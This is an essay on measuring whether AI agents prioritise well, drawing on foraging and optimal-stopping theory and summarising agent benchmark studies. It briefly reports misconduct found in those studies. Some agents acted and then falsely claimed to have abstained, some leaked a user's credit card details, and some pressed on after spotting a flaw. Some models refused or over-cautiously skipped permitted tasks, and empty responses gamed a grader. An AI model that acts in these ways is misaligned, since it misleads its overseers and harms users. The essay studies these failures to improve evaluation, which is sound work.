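# Measuring whether autonomous agents know what not to pursue

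## What does a record of an agent's actions leave out?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools, such as a web browser, a code editor or a database. The model writes a message that triggers a tool call, receives the result as new input, and repeats this loop until it submits its work or reaches a limit on time, steps or cost. The scaffold is the software that supplies the prompts and tools and runs the loop. A trajectory, also called a transcript, trace or log, is the full record of one run. It contains the instructions, any reasoning the model wrote down, and every tool call and result.

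Evaluators usually score only the end of the run. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, uses a flight-booking agent to distinguish trajectory from outcome. The agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of coding agents based on real bug reports, also scores the outcome. The grader runs the project's own test suite, and a fix passes only if the failing tests now succeed and nothing else has broken. The agent's score is the share of tasks it passes.

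Judging an agent by the record of its actions takes little effort and is often good enough when the agent has one task at a time. It works less well when the agent has more possible work than time, because much of its competence then lies in deciding what not to pursue.

### Twelve bug reports, four hours

Suppose a software team gives an agent twelve bug reports and four hours. One tool call fetches all twelve as a single long page. The agent fixes the three at the top, the tests pass, and time runs out.

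This record is consistent with several explanations. The agent may have compared all twelve bug reports, estimated how long each fix would take and how many users each bug affected, and concluded that the three it fixed were the best use of the afternoon. It may have compared all twelve, misjudged most of them, and picked the right three by luck. Or it may have started at the top of the list, and the other nine reports, though included in the model's input, had no effect on anything the model wrote or did afterwards.

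The tool calls and the score, three out of twelve, are the same in each case. But if the team shuffles the page and the bug that destroys customers' data ends up eleventh, only the agent that can compare the reports is likely to get to it.

Nobody fixed report 7. There are at least five possible explanations, and they lead to different expectations about what the agent would do with more time.

| State of the report | What happened | With two more hours |
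|---|---|---|
| Unavailable | The faulty code sits in a repository that the agent cannot open | No change |
| Unnoticed | The report was on the page but never entered the agent's decision | Hard to predict; the agent may stop early and leave it untouched |
| Noticed but not weighed | The agent listed it in a summary and never compared its value or cost with anything | Depends on whether something prompts a comparison |
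| Weighed and declined | The agent judged that the fix would take too long for the few users it would help | The agent takes it up if it is now the best use of the time |
| Postponed | The agent intended to fix it and put it next in line | The agent starts on it |

This is a working classification, not a validated coding scheme, and the boundaries between its categories are not sharp. A report that the agent keeps postponing until time runs out has the same outcome as one it declines.

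The hardest states to tell apart are probably those in the middle rows, since proof that an agent saw something is weak evidence that it weighed it. *SWE-Residual* (2026), a study of coding agents that take over another agent's unfinished work, gives an example. The researchers looked at files that the correct solution changes but that the earlier agent had left alone. Starting from scratch, agents changed these files in 40.5% to 47.9% of runs. When they inherited the earlier work, they did so in only 6.7% to 15.0%. They had not overlooked the files, or not always: in 37.6% to 64.0% of the runs with inherited work they opened them and left them as they were. The researchers call the pattern acceptance bias, meaning that the agent takes the existing work, in place of the original request, as the definition of what remains to be done. That is a plausible reading. Still, a file that the agent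 opened and did not edit is compatible with an agent that considered an edit and thought it unnecessary, and also with one that never asked itself the question. (Agents also tend to pass over ready-made solutions that they have come across, as *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) found.)

### Declining, refusing and pausing

An agent that has clearly weighed an option and held back may have done so for reasons other than priority. Suppose one report in the backlog asks for a change that would let a manager read employees' private messages. The agent should probably refuse because the request is harmful. A second report says only "export is broken" and names no product, and a third needs a change to the live database that nobody has authorised. In both cases the agent should pause and ask. A fourth complains of a misaligned icon. That request is harmless and complete, and the agent has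 permission to fix the icon and could do so in half an hour. It declines because the opportunity cost, meaning the value of the best other use of that time, is higher than the value of the fix.

The difference matters because each decision would change for a different reason. With more time, the agent might work on the icon, but more time should not change its refusal. The pause ends when somebody answers the question.

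Most research on agents that hold back concerns refusing and pausing. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks in which one version is fine to carry out and the other has a single flaw that should make the agent refuse or ask. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. The flaws come from eight scenarios, including missing details, conflicting evidence, failing tools and high stakes. None of the eight tests whether the agent recognises that something else deserves its time more, so the benchmark provides little evidence about how well agents prioritise.

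On the versions that called for restraint, agents stopped and explained themselves in 59.9% of runs. In 17.8% they withheld the action but never said that they were refusing or asking, which in a backlog would look just like declining a task as low priority. In another 2.6% they took the action and then claimed to have abstained, so an agent's own account of what it left alone needs checking too. When the flaw could be discovered only during the work, agents in 74% of the failing runs had already received the tool result that revealed it and carried on.

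Some bug reports need no work. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, cite an estimate that duplicates can make up as much as 49% of reports. They gave agents 200 reports of bugs that had already been fixed, and the agents made unnecessary changes to the code in 35 to 65% of cases. When told to reproduce the bug first and abstain if it was gone, GPT-5.4 mini left the working code alone in 88.5% of cases, up from 60.5%. But when a bug had only a partial or incorrect fix and the code still needed work, the same instruction led the model to wrongly leave the code alone in 93.6% of cases, up from 77.3%. An agent that abstains more often is therefore not necessarily better at judging which reports need work.

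### What the score rewards

A pass rate counts all of these cases as "not done", and sometimes counts much worse conduct the same way. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a project that ran nine models on nine benchmarks, that graders for web agents give the same zero to an agent that abstains from answering as to one that leaks a user's credit card details online while attempting the task. Restraint can also lower a score directly. One of the nine benchmarks tells agents not to guess, and some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, withheld answers even though they had found the right information, because they were unsure it was sufficient.

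Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue in *Designing for Doubt* that the problem is systematic. They use "compliance bias" to mean the incentive for agents to proceed even when proceeding is not justified. For example, an agent that lacks a customer's record number can ask for it or guess. Asking uses up steps, and the agent may run out of them. A guess may be right, and a grader that looks only at the final state of the database cannot distinguish a lucky guess from a careful check. Under that scoring, guessing is at least as good a policy as asking. They trace the incentive through three well-known benchmarks (AgentBench, WebArena and GAIA) and in commercial measures such as task completion rate, which also fall when an agent stops to ask. Careless grading can also reward doing nothing. They cite an audit in which an agent that returned only empty responses scored 38% on a customer-service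 benchmark.

They propose "informed abstention" as a remedy: the agent pauses, names what is missing (a detail, a confirmation of the current state, or an authorisation) and takes a definite step to obtain it. They tested this on seven models, by their count from seven families, in 144 simulated scenarios from personnel administration and server operations. In 120 hazardous scenarios something was missing, and in the other 24, the safe ones, it was supplied. With no policy on pausing, the models held back in 50.8% to 80.0% of the hazardous scenarios. A software checkpoint that inspected each tool call before it ran raised this to between 87.5% and 90.8%, and the models still completed 75% to 91.7% of the safe scenarios. Written advice to be careful worked less well, and it cut GPT-4o's completion of safe tasks from 79.2% to 4.2%.

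Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian stress that these results are preliminary, and the comparison is also slightly confounded. The prompt in the condition without a policy told models to proceed efficiently and not to delay, which presumably caused some of the haste. The checkpoint prompt also told models not to ask again once the user had approved, so the checkpoint may not account for all of the recovery on safe tasks. Some models erred towards caution even without being told to be careful. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, completed only 29.2% of the safe scenarios in that condition. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian count this caution as a second form of compliance bias, which stretches the term.

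The argument about incentives still holds despite these doubts, because it depends on how graders award points, and it also applies to priorities. An agent scored by the number of reports it closes gets the same credit for three cosmetic fixes as for three urgent ones, and no credit for working out that the other nine could wait. An agent that learned from this score would do well to pick the quickest fixes, regardless of their value. A fairer score would need some estimate of the value of the work left undone.

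### How far the logs help

If the score leaves out the evidence, evaluators can go back and read the trajectories. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue for doing this routinely. Their main example is τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer while following a written company policy. The researchers searched the logs of 13 agents for tasks that almost none of them passed, or that the more capable agents failed more often. They had language models judge whether the failures were fair, then checked every task by hand. They found that 25 of the 50 tasks were flawed because the expected answer contradicted the policy, the customer's instructions were ambiguous, or the database or the grader contained an error. Removing those tasks raised the average share of tasks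 that agents passed in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

The arithmetic implies that agents almost never passed the flawed tasks consistently, so much of their apparent incapacity came from the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores, but the logs showed that GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give way on 13 tasks in which the simulated customer pressed for an exception to the rules.

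One objection is that only outcomes matter in the real world, even when an agent reaches them by an odd route. Kirgis and colleagues answer that a benchmark exists to predict behaviour elsewhere, and that a success which depends on a quirk of the test may not survive a change of setting. The shuffled backlog is a small example of this. A more practical objection is that reading logs at scale means relying on language models as judges, which also make mistakes. The two judges in the airline study flagged 35 and 33 tasks as flawed, against 25 in the researchers' own check, and a separate manual review at Amazon agreed with that check on only 41 of the 50 tasks. Even so, the scores alone would have given no reason to suspect the test.

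Refusals are especially easy to find in logs. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 cybersecurity exercises. About 30% of one model's attempts were failures with suspiciously long transcripts, in which 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". It had mostly typed these into the tool for submitting answers. The model hadn't tried the exercises, so you can't tell from its score whether it was able to solve them. Other models made what the institute calls soft refusals. They worked for a while, then declared the task impossible or asked the user for help, and stopped calling tools. That is closer to giving up than to refusing on principle, but both count as failures in a pass rate.

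Refusals are the easiest omissions to find in a log because the agent usually puts them into words, but even they can be missed. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for refusals behind some unexpectedly low scores. A scan for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" caught a few, but a reading by hand found clear refusals that used none of the keywords. An agent may also leave a bug report for another day without writing anything about the decision. In the cybersecurity study, one model left more than three quarters of its commentary messages empty, and two others hardly used the reasoning mode that the evaluators had switched on. If an agent that terse did the backlog run, the log would contain a page of twelve reports followed by three fixes, with no explanation of the choice.

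## When is an option not worth pursuing?

An evaluator needs a standard for judging whether the agent was right to reject report 7. Nearly every report in a backlog is worth something to somebody, so the standard can't be that the report was worthless. Ecologists faced the same difficulty with animals, which routinely pass by food they could eat. They developed optimal foraging theory, a family of models for judging a rejection by what the animal could otherwise gain in the same time.

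Optimal foraging theory began in 1966 with separate papers by MacArthur and Pianka and by Emlen. *Optimal foraging* (Pyke, Pulliam and Charnov, 1977) reviewed the theory's first decade and grouped the research by four decisions an animal makes: what to eat, which kind of patch to feed in, how long to stay in each patch, and how to move about. The decisions about what to eat and how long to stay have the closest counterparts in an agent's work.

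### What to take on

The diet model describes a forager that searches, comes across items one at a time, and either takes each item or goes on searching. Each type of item has an encounter rate λ (how many the forager meets per hour of search), a value e, and a handling time h, which is the number of hours it takes to pursue and use one item. In an hour of search the forager meets λ items of a given type, gains λe from them and spends λh hours handling them. Adding this up over the types that it accepts, and dividing the gain by the total time, gives the long-run rate of gain:

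R = Σλe / (1 + Σλh)

The 1 stands for the hour of search. The sums include only accepted types, so the forager must decide which types to accept.

Suppose the present diet yields a gain of G in D hours, so that R = G/D. Adding one more type changes the rate to (G + λe) / (D + λh), which is the average of the old rate, G/D, and the new type's profitability, e/h, weighted by D and λh. The new rate lies between those two values, so adding the type raises R if its profitability is above the old rate and lowers R if it is below. The forager should therefore rank the types by profitability and add them from the best down until the next one is less profitable than the rate it already gets from the better ones. It should decline that type and every lower-ranked type whenever it meets them.

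A forager meets two types of task, A and B, that each take 2 hours. A is worth 10, so its profitability is 5 an hour, and B is worth 4, so its profitability is 2 an hour. If A turns up once per hour of search, a forager that does only A earns 10 / (1 + 2) = 3.33 an hour. At that rate it would earn 6.67 in the two hours a B takes, so it should decline B, which is worth only 4. If A turns up just 0.2 times per hour of search, doing only A earns 2 / (1 + 0.4) = 1.43 an hour, or 2.86 in two hours, so the forager should accept B. The decision changes when A turns up once every three hours of search, because doing only A then earns exactly 2 an hour, which is B's profitability.

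B's own encounter rate does not affect whether B is worth pursuing. It affects only B's weight in the average, so it determines how much B changes the overall rate, but not whether B raises or lowers it.

| B's per hour of search | Rate from taking both, A common (1 per hour) | Rate from taking both, A scarce (0.2 per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 1.43 |
| 0.1 | 3.25 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 2.80 | 1.76 |
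| 10 | 2.17 | 1.96 |

An evaluator can test whether an agent follows this rule by varying how common each kind of bug is. If urgent bugs become rarer, the agent should start to accept cosmetic ones. If cosmetic bugs become more common and the supply of urgent ones stays the same, it should still decline the cosmetic ones. An agent that accepts more cosmetic bugs only because the backlog contains more of them is responding to the wrong quantity, even if it fixes each one flawlessly.

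### When to leave a source

Many options are sources an agent can keep working at rather than single items. A database, a promising line of argument or a debugging session tends to yield less the longer the agent works at it, so the agent has to decide when to leave. The ecologist Eric Charnov worked out the answer in the 1970s, now called the marginal value theorem. Let g(t) be the total gain after t hours in a source, and s the time it takes to reach the next one. If all sources are alike, the long-run rate of gain is g(t) / (s + t). Setting its derivative to zero gives g′(t) = g(t) / (s + t). The agent should therefore leave when the source's current yield has fallen to the average rate for the whole environment, including travel time.

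Suppose a source gives 8 useful findings in the first ten minutes, 4 in the next ten, then 2, then 1. The best time to leave depends on how long it takes to reach a fresh source:

| Minutes in the source | Total findings | Findings per hour, 5 minutes' travel | Findings per hour, 20 minutes' travel | Findings per hour, 60 minutes' travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | **32.0** | 16.0 | 6.9 |
| 20 | 12 | 28.8 | **18.0** | 9.0 |
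| 30 | 14 | 24.0 | 16.8 | **9.3** |
| 40 | 15 | 20.0 | 15.0 | 9.0 |

If travel takes five minutes, the searcher should leave after ten minutes, although the source still holds nearly half of its findings. If travel takes an hour, the searcher should stay for thirty minutes. It should also leave sooner if sources elsewhere are richer. *MVT Explorer* (Pavlic, 2026) describes the long-run rate as an opportunity cost of time, since each further moment in a source has to be worth at least that much. The same rate sets the acceptance threshold in the diet model, where it determines whether B is worth two hours.

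An AI agent may need only a single tool call to move to another source. If so, and if the other sources are about as good, the theorem implies that visits should be short, and many half-read documents in a trajectory may be a sign of good judgment.

### From food to information

Pirolli and Card (1995), in *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments*, applied these models to people searching for documents, replacing energy with the value of information. They applied Charnov's theorem to Scatter/Gather, a program that sorted a large collection into about ten clusters of related documents, and treated each cluster as a patch. The user saw some typical words and three titles for each cluster, and could open it or split it further.

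Within each cluster, the program listed relevant and irrelevant titles in no particular order, so a reader found relevant ones at a steady rate and had no reason to leave a good cluster before the end. Pirolli and Card calculated that if the program listed the titles most likely to be relevant first, the reader would find relevant ones quickly at first and then more slowly. The best policy would then be to leave each cluster earlier, and the reader would find more relevant titles per hour overall. This implies that a good searcher with a better search tool should read less of each source.

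Pirolli and Card treated the choice between clusters as a diet problem, and used junk mail to illustrate the point about abundance. If there are better things to do than read junk mail, that remains true however much of it arrives. The paper is mainly an argument for a way of modelling, and its data are thin. The timings came from four people, including Pirolli and Card themselves. They also warn that a document's value depends on the searcher's task and may change as the task proceeds, which applies to any test of agents.

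A searcher usually has to guess a source's value before opening it. *Information foraging* (Pirolli and Card, 1999) added models of information scent, the nearby cues a searcher uses to estimate what lies further off. These cues include titles and highlighted text, and a strong scent makes people more willing to explore a source, while a weak one may lead them to abandon it (Azzopardi and Roegiest, 2026, *Information Farming*). For an AI agent, the scent might be a file name, a search snippet or the first line of a bug report. *Scent of Knowledge* (2025) extends the idea by treating a language model's own reasoning steps and follow-up queries as a running estimate of where good information lies.

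An agent can reasonably reject a valuable option if its scent, the cues to its value, is misleading. Report 7 might read "minor display problem" when the actual bug corrupts invoices. An agent that declined it based on that description made a reasonable decision with a bad result, and an evaluator who knows the true value should not mistake this for a failure to compare options.

Azzopardi and Roegiest doubt that foraging will remain the right way to describe how people find information. They argue that generative AI moves the effort from travelling between sources to shaping an answer through successive prompts, and they compare this to the shift from gathering to farming. An agent that searches on someone's behalf still has to decide which sources to open and when to give up on them, even if Azzopardi and Roegiest are right about the people who write the prompts.

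### How well the models fit

Looking back over fifty years, Pyke (2019), in *Optimal Foraging Theory*, judges the theory more successful in its qualitative predictions than in its quantitative ones. Charnov (1976), in *Optimal foraging*, found that a praying mantis chose prey as his diet model predicted, but argued that several other explanations remained possible and that energy might be only one of the factors involved. The classic tests of patch leaving, which Pyke recounts, used birds in aviaries with artificial food patches. As predicted, the birds spent less time per patch when the habitat was richer and more when patches were further apart. In one of these experiments, their average times also came close to the predicted ones once the researchers accounted for the different amounts of energy used in flying and feeding.

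People become choosier in rich environments too. Garrett and Daw (2020), in *Biased belief updating and suboptimal choice in foraging decisions*, turned the diet problem into a computer game. Options appeared one at a time, each worth a high or low number of points and requiring a short or long wait. The best type (high reward, short wait) was most frequent in the rich block, and the worst type was most frequent in the poor block. Across two experiments with 40 and 38 participants, acceptance changed most for the middling options, as the theory predicts, though by less than would be optimal. *Activity in human dorsal raphe nucleus signals changes in behavioural policy* and *Humans are more prosocial in poor foraging environments* also report that people pursue an identical opportunity more often when the surroundings are poor.

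The order of the blocks in Garrett and Daw's game also mattered. Participants clearly adjusted when they went from a poor block to a rich one, but those who went from rich to poor barely adjusted and turned down options they should have taken, apparently because they still expected something better. A model with separate learning rates for good and bad surprises fitted the choices better than one with a single rate, and good surprises had the larger effect. Testing AI agents in both orders would be useful, because an agent whose acceptance threshold looks right in a fixed environment may be slow to lower it when conditions get worse.

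The most common error in deciding whether to leave is staying too long. *Research on re-searching* found people close to the theorem's prediction in a berry-picking task, with some overstaying. *Sex differences in patch-leaving foraging decisions in rats* found consistent overstaying in rats and suggests they may be seeking more than food, such as knowledge of their surroundings. In *Differential patch-leaving behavior during probabilistic foraging in humans and gerbils*, people overstayed despite being told beforehand that an exhaustive search would hurt their results, but gerbils did not overstay. Rats in *Reward maximization assessed using a sequential patch depletion task* stayed too long when moving was quick and left too early when it was slow, so they adjusted to travel time in the right direction but not enough.

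Artificial agents trained from scratch by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from rewards, show the same bias. In *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) trained twelve agents in a simulated world with two patches. A patch gave less reward with every step an agent spent in it, and refilled when the agent entered the other one. The agents learned to leave before a patch was empty, and stayed about 9.6 steps longer for each extra metre between patches. On average, they left 15.8 steps later than the optimal time under the theorem.

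Much of that excess may come from comparing the agents with an optimum that didn't discount future rewards as their training did. With discounting, a small reward now could outweigh a larger one that required a walk. When Wispinski and colleagues recalculated the optimum with the same discounting, the average excess shrank to 0.9 steps, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The agents may therefore have judged well when to leave, given the slightly different goal they were trained on, but leaving times alone cannot distinguish this from poor judgment.

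*World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues, 2025) attributes good leaving decisions to prediction. Its agent DreamerV2, which learns a model of its environment and plans within it, left patches at close to the times the theorem predicts, though slightly late in most settings. PPO, an agent without such a model, overstayed far more, and stayed longest where the patches were closest together and it should have left soonest. The evidence for this explanation is weak because Fonseca and colleagues did not tune either algorithm, and Wispinski and colleagues' agents came close to the discounted optimum without an explicit model of the environment.

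### Do language models forage?

Some behaviour of language models resembles foraging. Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026), in *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models*, asked five small open models to name as many animals as they could. Like people, the models produced runs of related animals and then jumped to another category. In four of the models, the researchers estimated which words the middle layers were inclined to produce, and found that a jump became more likely as the current category ran out of strongly active, unnamed animals. They could also make jumps more or less frequent by altering the models' internal activity. The task provides no measure of time or effort to compare with an optimum, so the experiment shows a foraging-like pattern but not whether the models switch at the right time.

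*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) put language-model agents into a simulated world where they had to collect energy. The agents made long moves more often than a random walker, a pattern the paper compares to animal search strategies. They gathered two to three times as much energy when the prompt gave locations as coordinates rather than as a map drawn in text characters. A low score in a foraging test may therefore reflect trouble reading the environment more than trouble choosing.

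*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of leaving an option. The researchers gave agents questions to answer with a search tool that they could secretly break, so that it returned paragraphs about something else. In some runs the tool recovered after one to three failures, and in others it never did, so neither quitting at the first failure nor retrying forever was the best policy. After each result, the researchers asked the agent whether the result was useful. They did this in a separate copy of the conversation and kept the exchange out of the original.

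All seven models whose judgments the researchers recorded called a broken tool's results useless 97 to 100% of the time. But after five such judgments in a row, five of the seven rarely acted on them, stopping the search to answer on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 would have done better by stopping. When the software forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 of 284 questions right, but left to itself it answered only one of them.

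To find out what made the agents stop, Zhang and colleagues compared decisions at the same step of a run. They compared cases where the agent had judged every result so far useless with cases where it had judged the latest result useless but an earlier one helpful. An agent that weighs accumulating evidence should stop more often when every result has been useless, but all four open models tested this way stopped less often. Stopping followed the evidence consistently only when the software forced the agent to answer after five useless results in a row.

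The agents may have kept searching because they saw no advantage in leaving. The basic prompt mentioned neither a limit on searches nor a penalty for failing to answer, and an agent that believes searching is free has little reason to stop. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried stating the limit and charging for each search. The smaller models mostly continued until the limit anyway, while Haiku 4.5, when told about the charge, answered almost every question regardless of the evidence. In another version, the agents could switch to a working backup tool, which is closer to moving between patches. Two of the Qwen models switched at the first useless result, but Llama-3.1-8B had switched on only 17% of questions by the fourth action. Most of the models in the study are small, and Claude Sonnet 5 did partly base its decision to stop on the evidence without being prompted to, so the failure may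 be less severe in stronger systems.

Stronger agents also make the opposite mistake of stopping too early. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined long research-engineering tasks in which the agent can submit work repeatedly and keeps its best score. In 66% of runs the agent decided to stop, typically with about two thirds of its time unused. When runs of the same model on the same task had a similar score at that point but continued, they gained another 4.8 points out of 100 by the deadline. The agents had nothing else to do with the time, so even a small expected gain would have justified continuing. They tended to stop just after submitting work, whether or not it had improved the score.

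Whether an agent stays too long with a broken tool or leaves a productive task early, it doesn't seem to compare what another hour there would bring with what it could get elsewhere. Developers can supply part of this comparison from outside the agent. *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a controller that signals a model to stop searching once its results have stayed below a set level of usefulness for several steps. This fixed cut-off is simpler than Charnov's rule, in which the threshold rises and falls with the quality of the alternatives.

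The diet model appears not to have been tested directly on language-model agents. A simple test would offer an agent a stream of tasks like A and B above and vary how often each type appears. If the agent accepted more B's when A's became scarce, but not when B's became plentiful, that would be good evidence that it compares options by opportunity cost. The agent's choices would need many repetitions because language models usually sample their outputs at random. *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats* found that both species also vary widely in when they leave a patch, in a way consistent with partly random decisions.

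### Where the assumptions fail

The diet model assumes that the forager knows the rates. A new agent facing an unfamiliar backlog does not know them, and has to learn from the reports it reads whether better ones are likely to follow. It can therefore reasonably accept some early reports that it would reject in hindsight, and spend some time on an option just to find out what its type is worth. *Normative theory of patch foraging decisions* (2020) similarly treats the decision to leave a patch as statistical inference about an environment that the forager cannot fully observe.

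The model also assumes that the forager meets items one at a time and recognises them instantly. The first assumption fails when the agent sees twelve reports on one page, since it can compare them directly and has no search to go back to. The second matters because the abundance of poor items is irrelevant to the decision only if they are quick to recognise. If recognising a B takes six minutes, and each hour of search turns up one A and twenty B's, then recognising the B's adds two hours to each hour of search. The rate from taking only A's falls from 3.33 to 10 / (1 + 2 + 2) = 2. If B's are any more common than that, the forager should start accepting them.

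Independence is perhaps the least realistic assumption for software work. Suppose that B is a broken test suite, and that repairing it cuts the time for every later A from two hours to one. The repair takes time that would otherwise have yielded 6.67, and it returns only 4 directly, so under the model it is not worth pursuing. But it also raises A's yield to 10 / (1 + 1) = 5 an hour, and the agent recovers the loss in about an hour and a half. A test that values each task separately would penalize the agent for making the repair, even though it was the agent's best decision.

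Whether an option is worth pursuing also depends on what is counted. Pyke notes that ecologists usually measure energy because they can't readily measure reproductive success, and that energy is a poor substitute when foods differ in nutrients or when feeding exposes an animal to predators. An animal that has to survive the night may do better to minimise its risk of getting too little food than to maximise its average intake. Similarly, if an evaluator counts every closed report as 1, A and B become equally profitable at 0.5 an hour. Pursuing A alone then yields only 0.33 an hour, which is less than the 0.5 from working on a B, so the agent should never decline a B.

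The rate formula also assumes the search goes on indefinitely. A forager with ninety minutes left can't finish an A or a B, however profitable they are.

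## When should a search stop, and what should a deadline change?

A long-run rate of gain is a poor guide when an agent has only ninety minutes left. The agent needs to compare what it already has with what it can still expect to find in that time. Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem. The searcher meets options one after another and each time either stops or continues. It should stop when stopping is worth at least as much as it can expect from continuing and choosing well afterwards. The hard part is calculating the value of continuing, which depends on what the searcher knows about the options to come, whether it can go back to earlier ones, and how much time or effort each look takes.

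### When only the best will do

In the secretary problem, an employer interviews a known number of applicants, n, in random order. After each interview the employer knows only how that applicant ranks against the earlier ones, and must hire or reject immediately. A rejected applicant cannot be hired later, and hiring anyone but the best of all n counts as failure.

The best policy is to reject the first k applicants, however good they seem, and then hire the first one who beats them all. To find k, suppose the best applicant comes at position i, somewhere after the first k. Every position has probability 1/n. The employer gets as far as position i only if the strongest of the i − 1 earlier applicants was among the first k, which has probability k/(i − 1). Adding up over the possible positions gives the chance of success:

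P(k) = (k/n) × [1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/(n−1)]

For large n, this is close to −x ln x, where x = k/n is the share of applicants rejected automatically. The chance of success is highest at x = 1/e, or about 37%, where it is also about 37%. With twelve applicants, the employer does best by automatically rejecting the first four, which gives a 39.6% chance of hiring the best applicant, compared with 8.3% for a random pick.

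Few agents face anything this severe. An agent can usually tell something from a bug report about how bad the bug is, and one that has seen many reports knows roughly what a bad bug looks like. *Learning When to Stop Searching* (Goldstein, McAfee and colleagues, 2019) shows how much such information can help. With 15 options, the best possible success rate is 38.9% for a searcher who sees only ranks and 59.9% for one who sees actual values and knows their distribution.

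People don't seem to improve at the ranks-only version. Seale and Rapoport (1997) tested it in the laboratory in *Sequential Decision Making with Relative Ranks* and found no evidence of learning, according to Goldstein and colleagues. Goldstein's team suspected that people would improve if they could learn what good options look like, so they built an online game in which players opened 7 or 15 boxes of money one at a time and won only by stopping at the box with the most. Players knew nothing about the amounts at first, but each player's boxes came from the same distribution in every game.

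In their first game, the 6,537 players stopped at about a quarter of the boxes they should have passed over, and passed over at least a quarter of those they should have taken. By about the second game they did as well as the best ranks-only policy, and with more practice they came within 5 to 10 percentage points of the theoretical maximum. They learned even though the feedback was misleading, since a bad decision sometimes wins. Players who stopped too early and won anyway were more likely to stop early in the next game, but this effect had disappeared by the fifth game.

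An AI agent that keeps no memory between runs can't learn the distribution from earlier runs. To test its judgment rather than its luck in guessing the distribution, evaluators should describe the distribution in the instructions or let the agent practise within the run.

### Offers that cannot be recalled

Most agents also get some credit for a good option that isn't the best. Suppose each offer is worth a random amount between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The searcher sees each offer's exact value, cannot return to one it has rejected, and must take the last offer if it gets that far. It wants the highest average payoff.

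Let V(k) be the expected payoff when k offers are still to come. With one to come, the searcher has to take it, so V(1) = 0.5. With k + 1 to come, it looks at the next one, worth X, and compares X with V(k), the value of rejecting it and going on. X falls below V(k) with probability V(k), in which case the searcher goes on and expects V(k). If X is higher, the searcher takes it. These cases contribute V(k)² and (1 − V(k)²)/2 to the average, so

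V(k+1) = (1 + V(k)²)/2

This gives V(2) = (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625, and so on. V(k) is also the acceptance threshold when k offers remain after the current one.

| Offers still to come | Threshold when value counts | Threshold when only the best counts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.775 | 0.856 |
| 4 | 0.742 | 0.825 |
| 3 | 0.695 | 0.776 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.690 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The right-hand column comes from the thresholds Goldstein and colleagues list for their game, in which a player must also pass over any box worse than an earlier one. With five offers still to come, an agent should take an offer of 0.8 if it is scored on the offer's value, but not if anything short of the best scores zero. An evaluator therefore needs to know which goal the instructions gave an agent before calling it too choosy.

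When a searcher is scored on the value of the offer it accepts, the offers it has already rejected should not affect its decision. A searcher that has rejected a 0.7 and now sees a 0.6, with one offer still to come, should take the 0.6.

*When to Stop* (Angelovski and Güth, 2017) tested people in nearly this situation, with 5, 10 or 15 offers worth between 24 and 123 points. Participants mostly stopped too early, especially when many offers remained. With 15 offers, they saw an average of 3.9 to 5.1, depending on the version of the experiment, but would have seen about six using the optimal thresholds.

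Depending on the version, participants stated all their thresholds in advance, stated each one as they needed it, or only accepted or rejected offers. Of those who stated ten-offer thresholds in advance, 27% raised the threshold at some point as offers ran out, or 43% if they had started with the longer searches. Only 6% of those who stated thresholds one at a time raised theirs, partly because they stopped before stating most of them. Some participants seem to have reasoned that a search that had gone badly for so long should at least end in success. An agent's stated threshold may also depend on when the evaluator asks for it.

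### Paying to look

In the problems so far, inspecting an option used no resources, and the searcher couldn't control the order in which options arrived. An agent with twelve bug reports can choose which to investigate first and can return to a report after looking at another, but each investigation uses time or tokens. The economist Martin Weitzman published a solution to this kind of problem in 1979. In his model, usually known as Pandora's box, each option is a closed box with a known inspection cost and a known spread of possible values. The values are independent of one another. The searcher opens as many boxes as it likes, in any order, and keeps the best thing it finds.

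Weitzman's rule gives each box a reservation value z, the sure payoff that would make the searcher indifferent between taking it and paying to open the box. If the searcher already holds z, opening a box worth X improves its position by X − z when X is higher and by nothing otherwise. At the point of indifference, the average improvement equals the cost:

cost = E[max(X − z, 0)]

The searcher opens boxes in order of z, highest first, and stops once the best value found is at least as high as the z of every box still closed.

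In this example, two boxes are each worth 0.5 on average. The first is worth either 1 or 0, with equal chance, and costs 0.05 to open. Its reservation value z solves 0.5 × (1 − z) = 0.05, so z = 0.9. The second is worth anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely, and costs 0.02 to open. Its average improvement over z is (1 − z)²/2, which equals 0.02 when z = 0.8. The searcher should open the first box first because its reservation value is higher, although it costs more to open and is worth the same on average.

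The advantage comes from being able to open the second box if the first pays nothing. Half the time, the first box pays 1 and the search ends. Otherwise, the searcher has lost only the inspection cost. This order earns 0.69 on average, compared with about 0.683 for the reverse order. Ranking the boxes by average value minus cost would give the wrong order, because the second box scores 0.48 on that measure and the first scores 0.45.

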